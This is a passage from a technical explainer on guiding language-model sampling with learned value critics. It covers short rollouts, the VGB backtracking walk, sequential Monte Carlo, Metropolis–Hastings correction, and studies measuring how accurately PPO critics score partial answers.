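A difference of 0.2 needs only 50 rollouts per candidate, so rollouts are more practical at a few forks with large differences. A system also doesn't need to be sure of every choice to benefit from them. Suppose two candidates drawn from the base model have success rates of 0.52 and 0.50, and the system gives each a single rollout, breaking ties at random. It picks the better one 51% of the time, a small gain on average, because independent sampling errors don't consistently favour the same bad token, whereas a biased critic can pick the worse candidate every time.

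Shorter rollouts cost less. The base model writes m tokens after the candidate, and the critic scores the result. The average of these scores estimates

V_mean(s, z) + (the critic's average value error m tokens later).

The second term is a bias that more rollouts can't remove. It may still be smaller than the critic's error on the candidate, since errors of opposite sign cancel in the average and the critic scores a longer text. An extreme case is the critic that was one token late, which gives the candidate's exact value once the base model adds one more token. If finished answers also get their true scores, tilted sampling then reproduces the target distribution, and the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.73. One extra token also helps the critic that could judge a block of bits only after its last bit.

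Short rollouts also reduce noise, because the critic's score replaces the random outcome of the remaining text. Suppose the scores after 50 tokens have a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a pass-or-fail result. Separating two candidates that differ by 0.02 then takes 200 rollouts each instead of 5,000. Halfway through the answer, this reduces the tokens needed for the choice from 5 million to 20,000. But if the critic overrates continuations of the worse candidate by 0.03 more than those of the better one, the average score favours the worse candidate by 0.01, and more rollouts make the wrong choice more likely.

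| Way of scoring a candidate | Bias as an estimate of V_mean | Noise | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic's score at once | The critic's error on the candidate | None | One critic call |
| Rollouts of m tokens, then the critic | The critic's average error m tokens later | Depends on how much the later scores vary | n · m tokens and n critic calls |
| Rollouts to the end | None | Highest for pass-or-fail scores | n times the remaining length |

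*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that short rollouts can perform about as well as searching the same distance ahead, with much less computation, though it adds that this is hard to prove in general. With 50 candidate tokens at each step, a full search three tokens ahead has to score 125,000 continuations, while one short rollout from each candidate for the next token gives 50.

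Two bounds from Bhattacharya and colleagues help explain the difficulty. The first compares the resulting policy with the best possible one, and its error term is the distance between the short-rollout values and the optimal values. As the rollouts get longer, their values approach V_mean, not V_max, so on a prompt that the base model solves 1% of the time, the error is 0.99 even with unlimited rollouts. The second bound compares the new policy with the one that writes the rollouts, and depends on how well the critic estimates that policy's value. It can guarantee that the new policy is an improvement, but not that it gives a good answer. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that designers typically choose search and rollout lengths by trial and error. In their own experiments, with a simulated robot that repairs a pipeline, the rollout length varied with the state.

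A smaller model could write the rollouts, but this changes the value they estimate. *ProAct* trains game-playing agents with value estimates from random moves, which take almost no compute to generate and are still useful for evaluating a position in a game such as 2048. Random tokens would be useless for evaluating a half-written proof. A small language model could continue the proof sensibly, but its success rate would show which openings it can finish, and a larger model might do better with a different one.

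## Backtracking and keeping several drafts

Greedy steering, tilted sampling and lookahead never delete a token they have written. A system could instead delete a bad token and try again, or write several drafts at once and drop the bad ones. With exact final scores, both approaches can come close to the target distribution π* even when the critic's errors would badly distort tilted sampling, but they need much more computation.

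### A walk that can delete the last token

VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), the algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues, treats writing as a random walk on the tree of prefixes. From a prefix s, it either appends a token z or deletes the last token, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

append z: π_ref(z | s) · V̂(s, z)

delete the last token: V̂(s)

The weights for appending are the same as in tilted sampling, and the only change is the option to delete. An empty answer has nothing to delete, and a complete answer can only lose its last token. In the version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, the walk also pauses at half of its steps, which stops it from alternating forever between odd and even lengths. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm returns the current text if it is complete and otherwise starts again. Botta and co-authors had earlier used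 backtracking with hand-tuned settings for when and how often to delete, whereas VGB uses the critic's scores to determine both.

If the critic is exact, the weights for appending add up to V̂(s), so the walk deletes half the time. It deletes more often when the critic scores a prefix higher than the text that could follow it. This lets later scores correct earlier choices. For example, the earlier critic whose scores arrive one token late can't guide the choice between 0 and 1, but the walk goes on to append another bit 59% of the time after a 1 and only 35% of the time after a 0.

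### Why the errors cancel at complete answers

In one example tree, the base model opens with Left or Right equally often and then writes A or B equally often. Every answer passes except Right-B, so the target gives each of the other three answers a probability of 1/3. The true values are 1 for Left and 0.5 for Right, but the critic assigns 0.5 to Left and 1 to Right. Finished answers get their true scores.

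At the start, the walk picks Left with probability 1/3 and Right with probability 2/3, as tilted sampling does. After Left, deleting, writing A and writing B each have weight 0.5, so the walk deletes a third of the time. After Right, deleting has weight 1 and writing A has weight 0.5, so the walk deletes two-thirds of the time. The critic's error makes the walk enter Right too often, but also makes it leave Right too often without finishing.

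| Answer | Target | Tilted sampling | VGB after many steps | VGB stopped at its first complete answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-A | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Left-B | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Right-A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Right-B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cancellation is exact for any tree and any positive scores. In the long run, the walk visits each prefix in proportion to

π_ref(s) · [ V̂(s) + Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · V̂(s, z) ],

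where the first term in the brackets is missing for the empty answer and the sum is missing for a complete one. The bracket is the total weight of the possible moves from s. Multiplying the expression by the probability of appending z cancels the bracket, so the walk moves from s to (s, z) at a rate proportional to π_ref(s, z) · V̂(s, z). It moves from (s, z) back to s at the same rate. The flows in the two directions balance everywhere, so the proportions stay constant once the walk reaches them.

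For a complete answer y, the expression reduces to π_ref(y) · V̂(y). If the critic's score for y is the true tilt, this is proportional to π*(y). Scores for unfinished text affect how much time the walk spends there and how quickly it converges, but they don't change the proportions of complete answers. If the scores for complete answers are wrong by up to a constant factor, the proportions are wrong too, but the error doesn't grow with the length of the answer.

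The walk has to continue past its first complete answer, as the last column of the table shows. Stopping there halves the total variation distance from the target, from 1/3 to 1/6, but doesn't remove all of the bias.

### What the guarantees cost

With an exact critic, each move is about equally likely to add a token or remove one. Completing an answer of H tokens for the first time therefore takes H² moves on average, or a million moves for 1,000 tokens. If each move adds or removes a block of 32 tokens instead, the same answer takes about 1,000 moves. Even after the walk reaches its steady state, the text is complete only about once in every 2H moves.

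The first theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues assumes exact final scores and a critic that is within a factor of 1 + ε_V of the true value at every unfinished prefix. Up to logarithmic factors, a run of

H² · (1 + ε_V)⁴ · log(1/δ)

steps then ends on a complete answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε_V)H), and the distribution of those answers is within a total variation distance of δ from π*. Repeating the run until it ends on a complete answer brings the cost to about H³. Longer pauses at complete answers would reduce this to about H², which Rohatgi and colleagues suspect is a limit for algorithms of this kind.

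A fixed critic error therefore makes the walk slower without limiting its accuracy. An error of a factor of 2 multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 16, and an error of 10% multiplies it by less than 1.5. Tilted sampling, by contrast, needs a more accurate critic for longer answers to guarantee the same distance.

The extra steps come from bottlenecks. The walk can reach the answers below a prefix s only by passing through s, which it does at a rate proportional to π_ref(s) · V̂(s). The share of the target below s is proportional to π_ref(s) · V(s). If the critic scores s 1,000 times too low, this rate is also 1,000 times too low, and the walk takes much longer to visit those answers often enough. If the score is zero, the walk never visits them. The proof adapts the analysis of a similar walk, which Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to turn approximate counts of a problem's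 solutions into nearly uniform samples of them.

The second theorem replaces the limit at every prefix with the averages over π* described earlier, and it doesn't require exact final scores. It gives a weaker result. Except for answers that make up at most a fraction δ of the target, VGB makes no answer rarer than the target does by more than a factor of

48H(1 + ε_V)² / δ.

For 1,000 tokens, with ε_V and δ both equal to 0.1, this factor is about 580,000. The number of steps grows as H⁵/δ⁴, which is 10^19 here before constants, though Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise the power of H. The theorem is useful because both numbers grow only as powers of H. In the letter task where the critic favours "a" by a fixed percentage, tilted sampling makes typical target answers too rare by a factor that grows exponentially with H. The guarantee also means that someone able to check finished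 answers can draw many from VGB, keep the best, and get an average score close to the target's.

### What backtracking gained in experiments

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at its first complete answer, so they tested the faster, slightly biased version. For language models with large vocabularies, they sampled 32 candidate tokens from the base model at each step instead of scoring every token.

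In the earlier three-letter experiments, VGB stayed closer to the target than tilted sampling did. Its average number of steps grew roughly with H² when the critic had plenty of training data, and considerably faster when it had little. In the parity task, the critic judges each block's deciding bit one token late. After a wrong guess, tilted sampling has to start over, while VGB deletes back to the wrong bit and keeps the earlier blocks. Once the critic had passed the first stages of training, VGB found successful answers of 32 to 50 bits in less actual running time than tilted sampling, and its advantage grew with length. Neither theorem covers this case, because a critic that hasn't learned the deciding bit gives a positive score to some prefixes that can no longer succeed.

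The most detailed numbers come from strings of balanced brackets, known as the Dyck grammar. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings in which 80% of the brackets were square, then asked it to complete a prefix of 16 round brackets. They trained a critic on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 answers with each method, without checking the finished answers:

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct answers |
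| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Tilted sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each 8-token block | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Choosing the best candidate for each token gave slightly higher accuracy than VGB but far fewer different answers. VGB kept the variety of tilted sampling and made far fewer mistakes, but it took 23 times as many steps. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, reduced this to about five times as many.

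When answers are easy to check, this saving matters less, because repeating tilted sampling until an answer is correct would take only about 29 steps (17/0.58). The case for VGB then depends on whether it produces correct answers in the right proportions. To test this, Rohatgi and colleagues gave both methods the true final scores on 12 unusual prefixes and compared where each method placed the opening brackets with where they fall under the target. VGB had the smaller error on all 12, averaging 0.25 against 0.39 for tilted sampling. VGB with momentum, which walks faster, did only about as well as tilted sampling.

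One can also draw complete answers from the base model until one is correct, which matches the target exactly. This took an average of 604 steps over the 12 prefixes, compared with 416 for VGB, though it took fewer steps than VGB on two of them. VGB's advantage is small here because the base model completed these prefixes correctly between 1% and 10% of the time.

The results for Python were more mixed. The small model Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a valid test for a function that appends an item to a list. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with tilted sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods did about equally well on the types of items in the lists and on the share of distinct tests. VGB produced valid tests more often when the critic received an average of the model's internal states over the whole answer, but not when it received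 only the state at the last token. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that the last state may mostly reflect recent tokens, which would make older mistakes harder to detect.

Backtracking can help even without a trained critic. For the one-sentence story without the letter "e", Rohatgi and colleagues gave a valid prefix of length h a score of α^(H−h) and an invalid one a score of zero. If the base model gives allowed tokens a total probability of P, the odds of appending a token rather than deleting one are P to α. With α = 0.1, the walk appends 90% of the time when P is 0.9. After the start of "hamburgers", P might be only 0.05, and the walk would delete two-thirds of the time instead of forcing a misspelling. A GPT-4o-mini judge found VGB's sentences more coherent than those of ordinary constrained decoding over a broad range of α.

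### Several drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps N drafts of equal length. In each round, it

- extends every draft by one token from the base model,
- gives each extended draft the weight V̂(new prefix) / V̂(old prefix), and
- draws N drafts from this set for the next round, with probabilities proportional to the weights, so that it copies some drafts and drops others.

After the last token, it draws one finished draft by weight and returns it.

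The critic's errors cancel here too, because a score that gives a token too many copies in one round reduces its weight in the next. In the tree where the critic has Left and Right the wrong way round, about half of a large set of drafts open with each token. Their weights are proportional to 0.5 and 1, so after the first draw a third of the drafts are at Left and two-thirds at Right. In the next round, the true final score replaces the critic's score, so a draft that passes gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 after Left and 1/1 = 1 after Right. Left-A and Left-B each make up a sixth of the drafts and have a weight of 2, while Right-A makes up a third and has a weight of 1, so all three are equally likely to be the output.

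Beam search, which always keeps the highest-scoring drafts, can fail even with an exact critic. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes H random bits. An answer scores 1 if its first bit and its entire second half are 0, 2^(1−H/2) if it opens with 1, and 0 otherwise. Throughout the first half of the answer, a prefix that opens with 1 has twice the value of one that opens with 0. With H = 100, a beam search that keeps 2^49 drafts or fewer drops every draft that opens with 0 and ends with a score of almost zero. Sampling from the target gives an average score of at least 1/3, because a third of its answers open with 0. Sequential Monte Carlo can keep drafts that open with 0 because it selects drafts at random in proportion to their weights.

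The number of drafts must be large enough to keep that random selection from distorting the result. In March 2026, Golowich and colleagues proved that with exact final scores, the output's total variation distance from π* is at most

√(C_act / N) · ( H + Σ_h √χ²(π*_h ‖ π̂_h) ),

where the sum runs over prefix lengths from 1 to H − 1. The coverage constant C_act is the largest factor by which the target makes any next token more likely than the base model does. It is 1.5 in the three-letter task, where the target raises the probability of a and b from 1/3 to 1/2. The chi-squared divergence is the measure of average critic error introduced earlier.

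Suppose C_act is 2 and an answer has 1,000 tokens. To guarantee a distance of 0.1, the bound requires 200 million drafts (200 billion tokens) with a perfect critic, and about 800 million drafts if the divergence is 1 at every length. These numbers are sure to be enough, but far fewer drafts may be enough in practice. Golowich and colleagues used 32 in their own experiments on maths problems.

The guarantee limits the distance from the target while assuming only a small average error, whereas VGB's second theorem guarantees only coverage under that assumption. The system can also extend all the drafts in parallel, so the waiting time grows with H, whereas VGB has to make at least on the order of H² moves in sequence. But halving the distance takes four times as many drafts, while VGB needs only a few more steps under a uniform error limit. Golowich and colleagues show that repeating sequential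 Monte Carlo inside an accept-or-reject loop gives a similarly fast improvement if the critic is within a constant factor of the true value everywhere.

A few badly underrated prefixes can make the divergence infinite, which makes the bound useless. For this case, Golowich and colleagues prove another version:

H · √(M · C_act / N) + Σ_h P(π*_h(s) / π̂_h(s) ≥ M).

Each term in the sum is the share of target prefixes that the critic's scores make at least M times too rare. If one target prefix in 10,000 gets a score of zero from the critic at every length, these prefixes add at most 0.1 to the distance over 1,000 tokens.

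### Why a perfect critic doesn't make one draft enough

With a perfect critic, tilted sampling is exact and needs only one draft. Even with a perfect critic, standard sequential Monte Carlo doesn't reduce to tilted sampling, because the base model writes each new token before the critic scores it. If it keeps only one draft, the critic has no effect, because there is no other draft to choose. In the three-letter task, two drafts both write a c in one round out of nine on average, which leaves no valid draft. Keeping the chance of this failure below 10% over 100 letters takes seven drafts.

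Golowich and colleagues prove that in some problems the standard method needs on the order of √H drafts to achieve any useful accuracy, even with a perfect critic. They fix this by using the critic to accept or reject each one-token extension. Their algorithm picks a random draft, extends it by one token and accepts the result with a probability proportional to V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix), repeating until it has N accepted drafts for the next round. With one draft and a perfect critic, this is tilted sampling. With more drafts, it has a guarantee like the one above.

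With an imperfect critic, longer answers still require more drafts. Golowich and colleagues show that any method of this type that doesn't look ahead needs at least on the order of log H / log log H drafts in the worst case, even if C_act is bounded and the critic is always within a constant factor of the truth. This lower bound grows very slowly. Without its constant factor, it is about 3.6 for 1,000 tokens and 5.3 for a million. Their upper bound on the number of drafts grows with H², and they leave the gap between the two bounds open.

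### Accepting or rejecting whole answers

Zhu and Lu correct tilted sampling after it has finished an answer. They use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general method that turns samples from the wrong distribution into samples from the right one. The system keeps a current answer and repeatedly proposes a new one, written independently by tilted sampling. It replaces the current answer with probability

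min( 1, w(new answer) / w(current answer) ),

where w(y) is proportional to the target probability of y divided by the probability that tilted sampling writes it. Tilted sampling divides by the average score of the siblings at each fork, and those averages remain in the ratio:

w(y) = product over the unfinished prefixes of y, after the first token, of (average score one token later) / (critic's score).

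Each factor compares the two quantities in the Bellman error, so the correction removes the effect of the differences between them that accumulate along the answer. In the small tree, the average score one token later is 1 after Left and 0.5 after Right, while the critic scores Left and Right at 0.5 and 1, respectively. The weights are therefore 2 for Left and 0.5 for Right. The system always accepts a change from Right to Left but accepts the reverse only a quarter of the time, which offsets the excess of proposals that start with Right.

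If every Bellman ratio is at most 1 + ε, each round multiplies the remaining distance from the target by at most

1 − (1 + ε)^(−2H).

With ε = 1/H, each round removes at least 13% of the distance, and about 32 rounds reduce it to a hundredth of its starting value. With 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed reduction per round is less than one part in 400 million.

For single tokens, a system can calculate the averages exactly from the base model's probabilities. For blocks of text, Zhu and Lu draw a pool of candidates at each step and use their average score both to pick one and to compute the weight. The accept-or-reject step stays exact because it accounts for the random pool. Their guarantee requires a pool whose size grows with the square of the number of blocks, H, so the total computation grows as H³. Estimating the averages separately would add a factor of 1/δ² to reach a final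 distance of δ.

| Method | Limit on the critic's error | Work to come within δ of the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGB | Value ratio below a constant everywhere | About H³ · log(1/δ) moves |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Chi-squared divergence below a constant at every length | About H³/δ² tokens |
| Metropolis–Hastings, token by token | Bellman error of order 1/H everywhere | About H · log(1/δ) tokens |

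All three rows assume exact final scores and omit logarithmic factors in H and constants that depend on the critic's error and on coverage. The Metropolis–Hastings correction needs the least computation when its condition holds, but it can only choose among answers that tilted sampling produces. In the parity task with eight blocks, about 255 of every 256 proposals would fail, and the correction would discard their correct blocks along with the wrong ones.

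### Two error limits that seem to conflict

VGB tolerates a critic that is wrong by a constant factor at every prefix. Zhu and Lu, however, prove that a constant Bellman error can make sampling exponentially expensive. Their theorem covers every sampler that learns about a problem only by drawing tokens from the base model and asking for the critic's scores. If it must come within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the target for every critic with a Bellman error of up to ε, its worst-case cost is at least on the order of

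(1 + ε)^(2H/3).

For 1,000 tokens, this expression is about 2 when ε is 0.001, 760 when it is 0.01, and 10^14 when it is 0.05. If the only limit is that a score changes by at most a factor of L from one token to the next, the computation required is at least on the order of L^(2H/3).

In the proof, most of the target's probability falls on answers that share one opening. Take ε = 1 and an answer of 90 random bits. The critic gives every prefix of up to 60 bits a score of 1. After one secret string of 60 bits, each further bit doubles the score, and after any other string each further bit halves it. The final scores are correct, so an answer gets 2^30 if it opens with the secret string and 2^−30 if it doesn't. Answers that open with the secret string hold just over half of the target's probability, although the base model writes that string only once in 2^60 attempts. The scores don't distinguish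 it from other strings until the sampler has written all 60 bits and one more. A sampler therefore has to try at least 2^60/6 strings, or about 2 × 10^17.

Zhu and Lu's proof uses 1 + ε possible tokens at each step, so 1 + ε must be a whole number. The argument extends to smaller errors if the base model chooses between two tokens at every k-th position, where (1 + ε)^k = 2, and has only one possible token at the rest.

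In this example, the critic's scores differ from the average score one token later by only a factor of 2, but the secret 60-bit string has a score of 1 and a true value of 2^30, or about a billion. VGB's first theorem covers this critic only if 1 + ε_V is at least 2^30, which makes the factor (1 + ε_V)⁴ in its bound on computation at least 2^120. That is well above the lower bound of about 2^60, so the results are consistent. Zhu and Lu also point out that the two results make different assumptions, since their lower bound limits the critic's local error and VGB's theorem limits its global error.

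By contrast, the errors of the critic that overrates prefixes ending in "a" by 10% don't build up. It scores a prefix too high relative to the next step after an "a" and too low after a "b", so the value ratio never exceeds 1.1. VGB's bound on the number of steps is less than 50% higher than with an exact critic. This critic's Bellman error is about 5%. The lower bound at that error is on the order of 10^14 for 1,000 tokens, but it applies to the worst critic with a 5% error.

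The bounds that Zhu and Lu prove for sequential Monte Carlo differ in the same way. If the Bellman ratio is at most 1 + ε, the bound on the number of drafts includes the factor (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)), which is about 10^127 for 1,000 tokens and a 5% error. If the value ratio is at most 1 + ε_V, that factor becomes (1 + ε_V)⁶, or 1.8 for a 10% error. The Bellman error is easier to measure, but it gives a much weaker guarantee.

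## How accurate trained critics are on partial text

The guarantees so far all assume some limit on the critic's error. Researchers usually check whether real critics meet such a limit by using rollouts. They fix a prefix, let the language model finish it many times, and compare the share of successful endings with the critic's score.

### What the rollout test can detect

For pass-or-fail scores, a success rate measured from 256 rollouts has a standard error of at most 0.031, which occurs when the true rate is 0.5. It falls to 0.019 at a true rate of 0.1 and to 0.006 at 0.01.

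The test is accurate enough to detect a critic that is wrong by 0.2, but not to rank closely matched siblings. The difference between two measured rates near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.044, so if one sibling is truly better by 0.02, the test ranks them in the wrong order about a third of the time. The test also takes a lot of compute, so researchers apply it at only a few positions in each answer.

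Most of the critics tested this way were built for PPO, which retrains a language model by making tokens more likely when the answer turns out better than the critic predicted and less likely when it turns out worse. PPO can work with a poor critic because subtracting a prediction that doesn't depend on the chosen token changes the noise in the updates but not their average. Steering uses the critic's scores to choose tokens, so errors affect the output more directly, and these results are only indirect evidence of how well a critic would steer.

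A PPO critic has to follow a language model that changes with every update, whereas a steering critic can learn the values of one fixed base model. The tests also use text the language model wrote without steering, so they miss the additional errors the critic makes on unfamiliar steered text.

### Accurate on average, close to random between next steps

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, first released in 2024, tested PPO critics on school-level and competition maths. By the usual measure, the critics had trained well. That measure is the explained variance,

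1 − (mean squared error of the scores) / (variance of the true values),

which is 1 for an exact critic and 0 for one that gives every prefix the overall average. It ranged from 0.7 to 0.9.

The critic looked less accurate in the rollout test. The main results are for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, with 256 rollouts per prefix. The share of critic scores within 0.05 of the measured success rate started low and rose to only about 65% during training. Noise in the measured rates explains little of this, since an exact critic would come that close 89% of the time even at a true success rate of 0.5, where the noise is largest.

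Many of the prefixes were probably easy to score, too. Kazemnejad and colleagues ran the same test on estimates from nine rollouts, and 70% to 90% of those were within 0.05. An average of nine pass-or-fail results is rarely that accurate unless the true rate is close to 0 or 1, so most of the prefixes must have been almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail.

The test closest to steering sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest score to the step with the highest success rate. For most of training, the critic did little better than random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. Estimates from nine rollouts found the best step much more often, so the steps differed enough for a good critic to tell them apart.

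The critic's error also grew as the answer went on, while the error of the estimates from nine rollouts shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had partly memorised early steps, which resemble its training data, and failed to generalise to later steps, which vary more. The rollout estimates improved because the outcome becomes more predictable near the end of an answer.

### How a high explained variance can hide poor ranking

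Explained variance covers all the differences between prefixes, and most of these have nothing to do with siblings. Some problems are easy and others hard, and some attempts have already gone wrong. Suppose the true values across a test set have a standard deviation of 0.4, while siblings at the same fork differ with a standard deviation of only 0.02. A critic that gets everything right except the differences between siblings has an explained variance of

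1 − 0.02²/0.4² = 0.9975,

but it picks the best of five siblings only 20% of the time.

A critic with lower explained variance can still rank siblings well. At 0.8, the typical error in this example is 0.18, nine times the typical difference between siblings. The critic can still rank siblings perfectly if they share the same error, because it cancels when they are compared, but its choice is almost random if each sibling has its own error.

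Alternative continuations of the same text often differ only slightly in their chance of success. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely change that chance. In one example, the model has to find the lowest or highest point of a parabola. Two steps in which it completes the square raise the success rate by 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six steps leave it unchanged. A critic could score most of this answer accurately without recognising the two steps that raise the success rate.

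### Why scores stay flat within an answer

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026), Li, Yan and colleagues describe a related problem they call value flattening. They compared critic scores with measured success rates at successive points in maths answers. The success rates often jumped or dropped sharply, while the scores changed little and sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

They trace part of the problem to the training target. In Monte Carlo training, every prefix of an answer gets the same target, the answer's final score R. Let v_t be the critic's score after t tokens, and let v̄ be its average over the T prefixes of the answer. Each error can be split in two:

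v_t − R = (v̄ − R) + (v_t − v̄).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the answer removes the cross term, because the deviations from v̄ add up to zero. This leaves

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)².

The second term on the right is the variance of the scores within the answer, so the training loss penalises any variation. If a successful answer gets scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its loss is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. A constant score of 0.5 would have a loss of only 0.25, even if the true chances of success were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

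Even with the penalty for variation, flat scores are not optimal over many answers. Suppose the model succeeds half the time and its first token determines the outcome. An exact critic gives 0.5 before that token and either 0 or 1 after it, for an average loss of 0.125. A critic that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Variation in the exact critic's scores adds to its loss, but their average is closer to the final score, which reduces the loss by more.

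When a critic often moves its score in the wrong direction, large changes in score raise its loss more than they lower it. If it can tell a good first token from a bad one only 60% of the time, it minimises its loss by moving from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4, not to 1 or 0. Flat scores can therefore be a sign that the critic can't reliably tell good tokens from bad ones. They don't necessarily harm greedy steering, but they make the steering from tilted sampling too weak.

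Li and colleagues also point to a second cause, the similarity between neighbouring prefixes. These differ by a single token, so the critic represents them similarly, and training on them moves its weights in nearly the same direction. Thousands of prefixes therefore provide much less distinct information than you would expect from their number, and their scores tend to rise and fall together.

Their remedy trains the critic at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, with a fourth at 95% for long answers. To measure the effect, they subtracted each answer's average from both the scores and the success rates, so that only variation within the answer counted. Compared with ordinary PPO, the mean squared error was 36% lower at the first position, 11% lower at the second and 21% lower at the third.

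These are the same positions the critic trained on, so the three figures don't measure how much it improved at other positions. The full score curves were also more accurate on the six problems Li and colleagues display. But each critic scored text from its own retrained language model, so some of the difference could come from the text.

Using fewer positions didn't improve the results by itself. The retrained language model averaged 36.6% on maths tests with three randomly chosen positions, 37.6% with ordinary PPO, and 45.6% with the fixed positions. This suggests that spacing matters, although the tests measured the retrained model and not the critic directly.

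During ordinary PPO training, the critic's average score for an answer got better at separating successful answers from failed ones, but the share of score variation within answers fell. A developer tracking only the first measure would have seen the critic improve steadily. With the sparse positions, both measures rose.

An experiment outside language supports the claim that flattening gets worse as the number of possible states grows. Li and colleagues trained critics on grid mazes with holes and slippery ice, where they could check the scores against known true values. When they used larger mazes with the same training set-up, the scores became smoother and less accurate.

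### A critic that sees other attempts

*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) gives the critic more information. Its method, πPPO, samples eight answers to each problem. When the critic scores a prefix of one answer, it also reads two of the others, normally one success and one failure, each labelled with its outcome. If all the others failed, it reads two failures and the correct final answer.

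If the language model stays fixed, these other attempts don't change the true value of the prefix, because the model writes each attempt independently. They can still help a critic that can't solve the problem by itself, because the critic can compare the prefix with a solution that worked and one that didn't. During training, when the language model is changing, they also show how capable it currently is.

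Liang and colleagues compared the critics from πPPO and ordinary PPO on 128 training problems per method, using 256 rollouts per prefix to measure success rates. At the last position tested, the mean squared error was about 0.05 for the πPPO critic and 0.15 for the ordinary one. The ordinary critic's error generally grew as the answer went on, as in the earlier tests, while the πPPO critic's error stayed fairly stable.

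Two ranking tests also compared the πPPO critic with the ordinary PPO critic. In the first, each critic scored a prefix from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt. At the final position, the πPPO critic scored the successful one higher about 94% of the time, compared with about 78% for the PPO critic. In the second, each critic had to find the prefix with the highest success rate among several attempts at the same problem. Chance-adjusted accuracy at the final position was about 50% for πPPO and 15% for PPO. On the usual scale, where guessing scores zero, these figures would mean picking the best of five candidates 60% and 32% of the time.

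Both tests are easier than choosing among siblings. Their candidates come from separate attempts, so they may differ in every step since the prompt, and near the end of an answer a wrong result may already be visible. The second test also leaves out sets of candidates whose success rates were too close to distinguish reliably, but steering has to choose among such candidates.

The critics did much worse on a more local test. Liang and colleagues compared the change in the critic's score from one reasoning step to the next with the change in the measured success rate. In the two kinds of step that made up about 90% of the sample, the correlation was close to zero for the ordinary critic and about 0.2 for πPPO. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variance in the changes. Rollout noise explains some of the shortfall, but a critic can separate successful attempts from failed ones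 very well and still predict the effect of a single step poorly.

The extra context made more difference than the critic's size. With a 4-billion-parameter language model, a πPPO critic of 0.6 billion parameters reached an explained variance of 0.655, while an ordinary critic as large as the language model reached 0.446. Liang and colleagues calculated these figures from the outcomes of single answers, which even an exact critic can't fully predict, so the figures aren't comparable with the 0.7 to 0.9 in *VinePPO*.

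It is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to steering. Removing the success and failure labels erased most of the improvement in the retrained language model, so the critic seems to need attempts with known outcomes. These are available for every problem during training, but a steering system that already had a verified solution to the user's problem could return it without any steering. The critic could more realistically be given labelled failures or solved examples of similar problems, but Liang and colleagues didn't test either for steering.

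### Predicted and measured changes in value

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critics at least predict if the value will rise or fall. This matters for steering because, when two candidate tokens follow the same text, the difference between their values equals the difference between the changes they cause.

In one maths answer, the model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 and then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The measured success rate fell by 0.992, but the PPO critic's score rose by 0.036. To see how common such errors were, Wang and colleagues sampled 512 answers at each of five points in training and ran 128 rollouts at nine positions in each answer. The critic's score and the success rate moved in the same direction in 50.34% of cases at the first training point and 45.91% at the last, compared with 50% for random guessing.

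Rollout noise makes these figures hard to interpret. With 128 rollouts per position, the difference between two success rates near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.0625. A true change of 0.02 would appear to have the wrong sign 37% of the time, so even an exact critic would disagree with the measurement that often. But noise only pulls the result towards 50%, so it can't explain a figure below that.

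The remedy in *TPPO* starts from Bayes' rule. For a pass-or-fail score, write V(s) for the probability of success from prefix s. A token a changes the odds of success by a simple ratio:

V(s, a) / (1 − V(s, a)) = V(s) / (1 − V(s)) · P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure).

If the odds of success are even and a token is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds become 2 to 1 and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Taking logarithms turns the product of these ratios into a sum, so the TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability. It learns from the same final scores as an ordinary critic and needs no extra rollouts.

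Writing the score as a running total changes how the network learns, because each number affects every later score in the answer and so gets a training signal from all of them. It doesn't guarantee that each number measures its token's true effect, because any sequence of scores between 0 and 1 can be written this way. It also doesn't make the critic consistent in the earlier sense, since nothing forces the average score over the next tokens to equal the current score.

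To isolate the effect, Wang and colleagues trained three critics for the same fixed language model:

| Critic | Right direction, all nonzero changes | Right direction, changes larger than one standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| Running total, cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

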